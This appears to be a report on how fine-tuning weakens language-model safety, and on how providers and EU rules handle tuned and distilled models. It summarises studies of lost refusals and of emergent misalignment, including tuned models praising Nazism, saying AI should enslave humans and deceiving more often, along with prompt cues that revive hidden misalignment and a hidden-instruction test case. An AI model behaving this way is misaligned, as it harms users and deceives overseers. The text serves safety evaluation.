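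Repeated testing shows how one set of weights behaves. If the customer retrains next month with the same data and settings but a new seed, the resulting model will be different, and the old result may not apply. To assess the training procedure, a tester has to train several models and report how much their results vary. This can be affordable for small models. Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 to train GPT-4o-mini once on Dolly, so five runs would cost about $190, excluding testing.

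The comparison with the source model needs the same care. If the source model happens to score unusually well on its one run and the tuned model unusually badly, harmless fine-tuning will appear to have made the model less safe. Chance variation in the opposite direction can hide a real loss of safety.

### Why refusals are so easy to lose

Several recent papers suggest that a fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request but no longer refuses it. In *DataShield* (2026), the internal activity of a Llama model still clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones after fine-tuning on harmless data, but the model's tendency to comply had increased.

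Guo and colleagues trace the change mainly to the model's last layers, which turn its internal processing into words. In their tuned Llama model, the signal for refusing still built up from layer to layer, but the signal for complying overtook it. Making one tuned version begin its answers with an apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. Ten examples are probably too few to teach a model which requests are harmful, so the tuned model probably still recognized them.

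In another of their experiments, copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model converts the final layer's activity almost directly into its next word, so the copy would carry over most of the behaviour whatever had caused the change.

A rival explanation is gradient conflict, in which a few harmless examples push the weights in directions that undo safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 examples that conflicted least. With one method of ranking the examples, the ordinary Llama model still gave unsafe answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Conflict can therefore worsen the loss of safety, but choosing low-conflict examples doesn't prevent it.

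Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute the loss of safety in fine-tuning to stock refusals. When they gave Llama 3 8B Instruct harmful requests, half of its answers began with the same few words. In a controlled experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as it learned an arbitrary, unrelated sentence. This suggests that it was memorising a phrase more than learning to respond to the request, and a memorised phrase is easy to overwrite. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' account, since the model could recognise harm well and still have only a weak link between recognising it and refusing.

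In further runs, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. The resulting model was much less harmful than models trained on the original answers. Most of the damage to safety therefore came from the content or style of the original answers, and little came from the training process itself.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) attributes harmful text to one mechanism shared across types of harm. Harmless fine-tuning did less damage to models that the researchers had pruned by removing some weights. If this is right, developers could weaken a model's ability to write harmful answers instead of relying entirely on refusals to block them.

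### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers harmless requests. In a *Nature* paper, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025 and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

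The fine-tuned model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. Across eight such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with three controls:

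- a model trained on secure code
- a model trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching
- a model trained to comply with harmful requests

None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. The second control used the same code, so its result suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters. Later evidence is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that another study found a small but significant effect even when users had asked for the insecure code.

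The 20% figure also depends on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers. On a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so a company that checked a tuned model only with a refusal test, such as SORRY-Bench, could miss this kind of misalignment. Misaligned answers were more common when questions asked for a reply in a code format like that of the training data, and some models that had seemed unaffected gave misaligned answers to these questions. Tests should therefore include the formats that the customer trained on.

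### Which models resist

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were much less affected than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the opposite of what is usually assumed about smaller models. A company that tested a dataset on GPT-4o-mini to save money and found no problem could have been badly misled about the effect of using it on GPT-4o.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less often in open models. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed, the kind of inconsistency Fraser and colleagues warn about.

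The two consistent cases were among the largest models, and Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open models and 13 training datasets.

The choice of data may explain part of the disagreement. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on their main test. That test includes questions about human safety, so some of the result may reflect what the medical data taught directly rather than a surprising side effect. Even so, a model's resistance to insecure code is poor evidence that it will resist other harmful data.

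A single misalignment rate can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Some models with low overall rates had large shifts in one behaviour. Of the eight behaviours, deception increased most consistently.

### Competing explanations for emergent misalignment

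One explanation is that the model learned internal features for a harmful character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning it to write insecure code strengthens them. Betley and colleagues cite several studies that support this, including one in which a "toxic persona" feature became active on questions unrelated to code after fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training.

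Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for the erosion account, since models that started out better aligned tended to lose more. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, though it may contribute, because Betley and colleagues also produced the effect in a base model, which had no such safety training to erode. A base model trained on secure code showed much less of the effect.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looked for the parts of the network responsible for misalignment in models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The researchers selected five attention heads (components that move information between words) in each model and replaced their output with that of the untuned model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model,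 so much of the medical model's misalignment must come from elsewhere.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on whether the effect reflects a stable change inside the model. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but most of this came from a difference in answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then realign them. Future studies could test whether answer length also helps explain Guo and colleagues' ten-example repair of refusals.

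### Defences and their costs

Developers can make a model more robust before anyone fine-tunes it, change the fine-tuning process or repair the model afterwards. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) reviewed 24 recent defences and found that more than 60% were tested only on a combination of datasets that no other defence used. The results in this table also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

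| Defence | Source | Measured benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 500 safety examples into Alpaca | Qi and colleagues | 19.7% harmful answers instead of 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo | Still far above the original 5.5%; 1,000 examples did no better |
| Use LoRA instead of training all weights | Guo and colleagues | 2.4% unsafe answers instead of 75.4% after 100 examples | 44.8% after 5,000 examples |
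| Retrain on 10 to 50 safety examples afterwards | Guo and colleagues | Refusals restored | Over 10 points lost on a reading test in one case |
| Prune the model first | *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* | Harmfulness score 32–88% lower after training on Dolly | Least effective in the largest model |
| Stop training early | Schreiber and Goldstein | No significant emergent misalignment from insecure code | 7% of the new skill lost on average, 25% at worst |
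| Cut the learning rate to 3% of the default | Schreiber and Goldstein | 76.5% less misalignment in GPT-4o | 2.3% of the new skill lost |
| Add a safety patch to the tuned weights | Han and Takahashi | About 8.5 points safer in the Llama group | Sharper trade-offs with over-refusal and general ability in the Qwen group |

Early stopping is the most disputed of these. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and picked the last one that wasn't significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. That standard can miss small differences. A customer would also need to run alignment tests throughout training to find the right copy. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is enough, because their Qwen model kept improving at its task after misalignment began to appear. With medical data, Schreiber and Goldstein never avoided misalignment on their main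 test while keeping 90% of the new skill.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make refusals more durable by training models to explain why a request is harmful. After further training on 10,000 harmless examples, these models still gave harmful answers to 59–70% of test prompts, compared with 75–87% for models trained on stock refusals. For Qwen2.5 7B, the further training raised the rate by 30 points with explanations and by 26 with stock refusals, so the advantage of explanations there came entirely from a lower starting rate.

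A model can score well on safety before fine-tuning and badly afterwards. In the same paper, one Mistral model gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of test prompts after safety training that used preferences between answers. After fine-tuning on the harmless examples, the rate rose to 75.4%.

Some defences may hide a problem without removing it. Schreiber and Goldstein describe inoculation prompting, which changes the training data to suppress an unwanted behaviour. It cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study of three defences used in production. All three made misalignment rarer, but particular cues in the prompt could still trigger it. Some of those cues were harmless, so an ordinary user could trigger the behaviour by accident, even in a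 tuned model that had passed a standard test.

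## Who checks and documents a customer's fine-tuned model

A customer who uses a fine-tuning API creates a model that didn't exist when the developer wrote the original model's system card. Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to businesses, describes the output of a tuning job as "a new model". In April 2024, OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained "hundreds of thousands of models" through its service, so nobody is likely to write a full card for each one.

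After a customer fine-tunes a model, the developer doesn't repeat its own safety training. Hossain and colleagues write that a provider therefore "implicitly assumes" that the original model's refusals will survive. OpenAI and Microsoft also test the tuned model before releasing it to the customer, but these tests cover much less than a system card does.

### Which models customers can tune

Companies mostly offer their smaller or older models for tuning, along with open models that anyone can download.

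| Service | Models offered include | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o | Active existing customers only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027; tuned models stop on 14 January |
| Microsoft | The GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families, o4-mini, GPT-5 (private preview), gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 32B, Ministral 3B | For GPT-4.1, existing customers can train until at least April 2027 and use tuned models until October 2027 |
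| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, open models such as Llama 3.1 | None announced with the launch |

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it planned to remove GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and their tuned versions in October.

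Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and will run tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for nine months after OpenAI stops. Under a schedule from June, Microsoft will retire the original GPT-4.1 a year before it retires the last tuned versions, so customers may be unable to run the original to check a tuned model against it during that final year. The list of models in the table comes from Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* as of May 2026.

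Google, by contrast, is adding fine-tuning options. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026. The launch entries for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon don't mention tuning. Google Cloud also offers a preview of reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a scoring rule instead of example answers.

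Customers who fine-tune these models often start with limited documentation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google DeepMind based its conclusion about dangerous capabilities in Gemini 3.8 Flash on tests of 3.7 Flash. A company that fine-tunes 3.8 Flash and relies on that conclusion is using test results from a model two steps removed from its own.

### Screening the data and training the model

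Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* gives the clearest public account of data screening. Microsoft says its service checks the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds content above a set severity level, it stops the job, tells the customer which categories failed and doesn't charge for the run.

OpenAI also rejects some training files, and customers have complained that it doesn't explain why. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports getting an "unsafe training file" error for data they considered clean. The thread doesn't establish whether the data was clean, but without an explanation, an honest customer has little basis for fixing a rejected file.

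Even a perfect screen for harmful content would miss an important problem, since fine-tuning on harmless data, such as Alpaca, can also weaken refusals.

Fine-tuning takes little data. OpenAI and Microsoft accept as few as ten examples and suggest starting with 50. Microsoft uses LoRA, which is somewhat reassuring because, in experiments by Guo and colleagues, it damaged refusals less than training all the weights did.

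Both companies save a copy of the model after each pass through the data but keep only the last three. This limits the use of early stopping to avoid emergent misalignment, because if the model became misaligned early in a long run, all three remaining copies could be affected.

A tuned model may also run in a different mode from the one the developer tested. For Gemini models that reason before answering, Google Cloud suggests turning reasoning off or to its lowest setting after tuning, because the tuning examples omit the reasoning. This makes answers cheaper but can also change behaviour. Grok 4 Fast, for example, gave dishonest answers more often with reasoning off.

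### The safety test on the finished model

OpenAI tests a customer's fine-tuned model when training ends. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories, including hate, threats, sexual content, instructions for self-harm, illicit acts and propaganda. Each category has a pass mark. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* promises safety checks for "all fine-tuned models".

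Microsoft runs a similar test. It simulates conversations with the tuned model, checks them for the same kinds of harm it looks for in the training data, and blocks the model if the rate of harm exceeds limits that customers can't change.

A model that stays within the limit passes, even if tuning has made it less safe. If the limit for a category is 10% and tuning raises a model's failure rate from 1% to 8%, the model passes despite failing eight times as often. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the pass marks or the number of test prompts, so customers can't tell how large a decline could go unnoticed. OpenAI lets customers view the results for their own model, but Microsoft stores only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable", so nobody can look up later how narrowly a model passed.

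The result of a safety evaluation can also depend on the test's version and date, even when the model's training stays the same. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer describes retraining GPT-4.1 mini with the same data, settings and random seed as a version that had passed, but the new version failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests that the cause was on OpenAI's side rather than in the data.

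Both tests focus on harmful content. None of OpenAI's 13 categories covers made-up facts, flattery, hijacking by instructions hidden in a document, or failure to follow the product developer's rules. Small models are often weak in these areas already. A test that mostly uses openly harmful requests could also miss emergent misalignment.

Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an evaluation that runs automatically after training, but only if the customer sets it up. This evaluation could be more relevant to the customer's product than a fixed test of harmful content, if the customer includes safety in it.

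Microsoft's 2025 safety evaluation page lists only OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. It doesn't cover the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that Microsoft now offers for tuning. For those models, the original developer, Microsoft and the customer are separate organisations, and the original developer may never learn that the tuned model exists.

Once a model passes, the customer can deploy it. In Microsoft's system, some employees may have permission to train models but not to deploy them, so a company can require its own review. But customers can also choose to have OpenAI models deployed automatically when training succeeds, before anyone at the company has tried them.

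### Monitoring in use

Providers can still watch how people use a tuned model, because it runs on their servers. Under the request checks it introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk, warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk ones and cuts off their access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. A customer can attach an anonymous identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI block one person without blocking the whole company. Google Cloud made similar identifiers generally available in November 2026.

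OpenAI describes these checks for GPT-5, and says it currently blocks individual users for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. The models customers can fine-tune through OpenAI are GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, so it isn't clear that these models get the same monitoring.

Monitoring of this kind is also designed to catch people misusing a model, so it is less suited to catching a model that gives bad answers to honest people. If a fine-tuned chatbot encourages a distressed user to hurt themselves, the user has done nothing that should trigger a warning or a ban. An output filter might stop the answer, but otherwise the company running the chatbot has to find the problem itself.

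### What the developer leaves to the customer

A card written at launch can't contain test results for a model that a customer trains months later. Google DeepMind published the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, about two months before tuning became generally available. At most, a launch card could report results from the developer's own trial runs, such as how far refusals fell after tuning on several typical datasets.

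OpenAI gives customers instructions in its fine-tuning guide instead. After describing its 13 categories, the guide tells customers to "conduct your own evaluations of the fine-tuned model" to make sure it suits their purpose. It doesn't refer to a system card. If a model fails, the guide directs the customer to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, for ideas about extra training data.

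Most of the guide's advice on evaluation is about whether the tuned model does its job better than the original. OpenAI recommends setting aside part of the training data and testing the model on it. This is a sound way to measure skill, but if the training data contains no harmful requests, the test won't either, and a model that no longer refuses such requests could get an excellent score.

OpenAI's *Model optimization* likewise has customers write and run their own tests. Until recently they could do this on OpenAI's Evals platform, which OpenAI scheduled to close on 30 November 2026, six weeks before the last tuned models stop running. OpenAI suggests moving to Promptfoo, a separate tool.

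### Testing the worst case in advance

A developer can't test every future version of a model, but it can try to make the most dangerous version itself and test it. If that version is below a capability threshold, versions made by less determined people should be too.

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI measured what gpt-oss could do after fine-tuning aimed at misuse. Once people can download a model's weights, the developer can no longer screen the data they fine-tune it on, block the resulting model or monitor its use. A refusal test on the released model would therefore have been weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with it.

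Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the results. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, and removed the model's tendency to refuse. They compared these versions with two groups of models:

- OpenAI's o3, which was available only through OpenAI and which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas
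- open models that attackers could already download, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen)

Fine-tuning improved gpt-oss's results in biology but made little difference in cybersecurity. The worst-case fine-tuned versions scored below o3 overall on OpenAI's internal tests, though on a set of outside biology tests the worst-case version was about level with o3. After comparing gpt-oss with other open models, OpenAI concluded that it might add slightly to the biological capability available to the public but didn't substantially advance it, which contributed to the decision to release the models.

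In the notation used earlier for inherited results, let W be the worst-case version's score. The developer can clear all other fine-tuned versions if:

W + E ≤ T − M

E now has to cover both errors in testing and anything outsiders might do better than the developer, such as finding better training data or building better tools around the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools basic. For an open model, E must also allow for future improvements, because OpenAI can't recall the weights if someone later finds a better method.

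The comparison with other open models is biased in a different way. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous tasks but not the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models, so it underestimated what attackers could already get from them. The increase in risk from gpt-oss may therefore have been smaller than it appeared. But Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open releases could gradually raise the risk to a dangerous level even if each one added little.

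OpenAI ran the study on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. The results cover the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, only if it remains the weaker model after fine-tuning. That is plausible given the difference in size. The condition matters because gpt-oss-20b is the one Microsoft lists for customer tuning.

The same method would be useful for models that people can tune but not download. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The provider controls the training method and can screen the data, so the worst case should be milder than for a downloadable model. Gemini 3.8 Flash would be a good candidate, because its reference model had already reached two of Google's alert thresholds.

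A worst-case test can't show that a model is below a risk threshold it has already crossed. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, so when customers fine-tune GPT-5 in Microsoft's private preview, safety in that area depends on the safeguards around the model.

A worst-case bound also applies only to capability. Wallace and colleagues deliberately removed the refusals to learn what the model could do without them. Their result doesn't show how often refusals weaken by accident when a business tunes the model on ordinary data. It also doesn't show whether the tuned model will insult a customer, invent a refund policy or give dangerous advice about self-harm, which even a model far too weak to help build a weapon can do.

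### A firm that tunes a model on customer-service records

Customer service is one of the most common reasons to tune a small model. Microsoft recommended GPT-4.1 nano for it in 2025, and AliciaFrame (2025) describes on Microsoft's community site how the company Decagon AI tuned GPT-4o-mini for its customer-service agents.

Suppose a broadband company tunes Gemini 3.8 Flash on 5,000 polite, accurate support chats. It turns reasoning off, as Google suggests, and puts the model on its website. The table shows how this affects the main claims in the 3.8 Flash card and the older cards it refers to.

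| Subject of the claim | After tuning | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Still true of the source, but now incomplete | Google for the source, the firm for its own records |
| Dangerous capabilities below the CCLs | Very probably still true | Google |
| General benchmark scores | Retest any that matter to the product | Either |
| Content safety | Retest | Google on its test set, the firm on its own cases |
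| Tone and unjustified refusals | Retest | The firm |
| Filters outside the model | True if Google applies the same ones to tuned models | Google |

The capability claim is the one most likely to still hold for the tuned model. Training on chats about routers and bills doesn't teach a model virology or hacking, and turning reasoning off is more likely to reduce its abilities than to increase them. If the firm had tuned the model on virology papers or exploit code, this claim would need retesting too, and only Google has the internal tests and thresholds to do that properly.

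Content safety needs retesting even though every chat was harmless. The card gives no absolute scores to compare against, so the firm has to run both the original 3.8 Flash and the tuned version on the same prompts, with the same instructions and reasoning off. A third run, of the original with reasoning on, would show how much of any change comes from turning reasoning off and how much from tuning.

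The firm also needs prompts that its records don't contain. Some should be openly harmful requests from a public test set. Others should reflect what could go wrong in this particular job, such as:

- a customer who mentions suicide during a dispute about debt
- someone who asks for a neighbour's address or account details
- a forwarded email with hidden instructions to issue a refund
- an ordinary question about a service the firm doesn't offer, to see whether the model invents one

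The firm should write many of these in the format of its support chats, since misaligned behaviour can be more common in the format a model was trained on.

If the tuned model handles 300 randomly chosen prompts of one kind without a single harmful answer, the firm can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar prompts is below about 1%. Whether that is good enough depends on how many chats the model handles. If it handles 100,000 chats a month and one in 1,000 contains such a request, a 1% failure rate would mean about one harmful answer a month. With 10 million chats a month, it would mean about 100.

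Google could run the harmful-content tests more easily than the firm, because it already has the prompts and the original model's scores. But it doesn't know the firm's refund policy or what the firm's customers tend to ask. The firm knows both but may have nobody with experience in safety testing. It would make sense for Google to report how the model's safety scores changed during tuning and for the firm to test the situations specific to its business, whichever of them the law treats as the model's provider.

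Outside researchers can do much less. Microsoft describes some tuned models on its platform as "available exclusively for your use" and doesn't allow downloads, so an outsider would need the customer's permission to test one directly. Without it, researchers can tune their own copies on similar data, as Fraser and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini, but these would differ from the customer's model. They can also question the finished chatbot on the customer's website, but they couldn't separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it.

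The firm will probably want to add new chats every few months. Google supports continuous tuning for 3.8 Flash, which means training an already tuned model further. Each round produces another model to test. The firm should compare each one with the original 3.8 Flash for as long as Google offers it, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed, and save the original's answers before Google retires it.

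## What laws, codes and company frameworks require for derived models

The European Union has the most detailed rules on when a developer can rely on tests of another model. Its AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and offers it in the EU. California and New York have passed narrower laws for the largest models. Coverage under all of these laws depends mainly on the computing power used in training, a criterion that suits flagships better than small, distilled or tuned models.

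Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. That is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

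Most of the detail on testing is in a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign have to show this in some other way.

### Conditions for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The Code, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has a formal procedure for applying one model's safety result to another. For each systemic risk, a developer picks a "safe reference model" and shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer". The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. A small model could therefore inherit a result on manipulation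 and still need a full assessment for cyberattacks.

A model can serve as the safe reference for a risk if:

1. it was on the market before the Code came out, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report
2. the developer has enough insight into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

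The first condition is easier for older models to meet. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 three months before the Code came out, so the model could meet this condition even though it had no system card.

A company can easily meet the second condition with its own models, because the Code assumes that it knows them well enough. The Code makes the same assumption about another company's model only if the company has everything it would need to assess that model, including the weights. A company that distils a closed model through a paid service would therefore struggle to use that model as its reference.

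The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant light-weight benchmarks. These must cover both general ability and the specific dangerous ability. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
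3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee raising the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

The second condition fixes the main weakness of the weaker-model argument by not letting a developer rely on general benchmarks alone. It is also strict, because a model can fail it with a single higher score. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, beat Claude Sonnet 4 on three of eight biology scores, so Anthropic would have had to argue that those gains were minor or didn't matter. The condition would have been even harder to meet for Gemini 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its reference, because Flash scored higher on every benchmark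 for which its card gave both scores.

The third condition is much weaker because it covers only differences that the developer knows about, though these include behaviour and safeguards as well as capability. A developer that hasn't compared how often two models deceive people, or how often jailbreaks work on them, may not know of any difference. The Code would be stronger if it required a behavioural comparison, as it does for capability.

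It is also unclear whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can serve as the reference for the next one. A reference model released since the Code came out must have completed the "full" assessment, which could exclude a model that skipped parts of it. If the AI Office allows this, several minor increases could add up to a major one.

### Which duties become lighter

| Duty | Most models with systemic risk | Similarly safe or safer models |
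|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation before release | Required, unless the developer can't find qualified evaluators | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Generally required for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
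| Published summary of the model's report | Required if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |
| Published summary of the company's safety framework | Required if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required if all the company's models qualify |
| Report to the AI Office at release | Required | Required, with reasons why the model qualifies |
| Serious-incident reports | Required | Required |

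The developer must still assess the model before release, but it doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid. It must also update its report early if something undermines the case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident or a material change in capability.

The exemption from publishing summaries matters most to the public. The AI Office may have a careful justification for a small model, but without a published summary, outsiders, including the model's customers, can't tell a justified exemption from a failure to test.

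Under the Code, a model's risk assessment covers its most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those that are "used widely". A small version that a company gives to all its free users would count as widely used. A developer can also write one report for several models if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new tests show it is more dangerous than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference or carry out the duties it skipped for the derived model. At the pace of Google's Flash releases, a derived model could be out of date before the deadline for reassessing it.

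### When a later version is legally the same model

Under the Commission's broad definition of a "model", a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. The lifecycle includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning and updates after release. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), describes such later work by the original provider as "never a new model".

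If a developer makes a successor by further training the flagship, the successor is legally the same model. A successor or smaller sibling with its own pre-training run is a new model and needs its own documentation.

Earlier tests may no longer be enough for a changed version, even if it legally counts as the same model. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously. Under the Code, if a deliberate change materially undermines the safety case, the provider must complete a new assessment before selling the changed version. Readers of a system card should also not assume that its test results apply to every version, because a legal rule about which versions form one model doesn't establish how any of them behaves.

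The European Commission's guidelines don't settle whether a model that a company distils from its own flagship is part of the flagship's lifecycle or a separate model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and gives this as a reason for its broad definition. But in its rules for counting computing power, it calls the teacher a "parent model" and leaves out the power used to train it.

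### The one-third test for customers

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

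For many language models, the Commission's formula for training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training.

Suppose a developer trained the original model, which has 100 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Training took 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. The one-third threshold is therefore 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

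A broadband company now fine-tunes the model on 5,000 support chats of 1,000 tokens each, making three passes through them. That is 15 million tokens, or 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if it adjusts all the weights. The threshold is about 440,000 times higher, so the company would need more than two billion chats to reach it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

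Computing power is a poor measure of how fine-tuning affects safety. Guo and colleagues drastically weakened a model's refusals with 100 harmless examples, using far less than a third of the computing power of the original training. The underlying legal standard is a significant change, so a small modification with drastic effects might still count, but a company that relied on the rough one-third test wouldn't look for such effects. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticises the lack of detail about what "significant" means.

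If a company crosses the threshold, its documentation duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

The test may not apply to fine-tuning APIs in the same way. The Commission says in a footnote that who counts as the modifier depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. With an API, the developer keeps the weights and runs the training, so the Commission could treat the developer as the modifier, which would leave it responsible for the tuned model. If the Commission treats the customer as the modifier, almost every tuned model falls below the threshold and creates no new provider duties. The customer may still have duties under the Act's separate rules for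 AI systems, which cover finished products built on a model.

### Computing power and distilled models

A developer that distils its own flagship can end up with a capable student far below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose it uses the 100-billion-parameter model above to teach a 10-billion-parameter student, which it trains on 5 trillion tokens. That training takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If the teacher generated a trillion of those tokens, producing them took roughly another 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the developer has to count if the text isn't public. The total is then 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, because the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP spent on training the teacher doesn't count.

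If the developer had instead made the small model by removing parts of the large one, the small model's compute total would probably start at the full 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission counts the compute used to train any reused weights. A developer could therefore have different duties for two small models with the same abilities, depending on how it made them.

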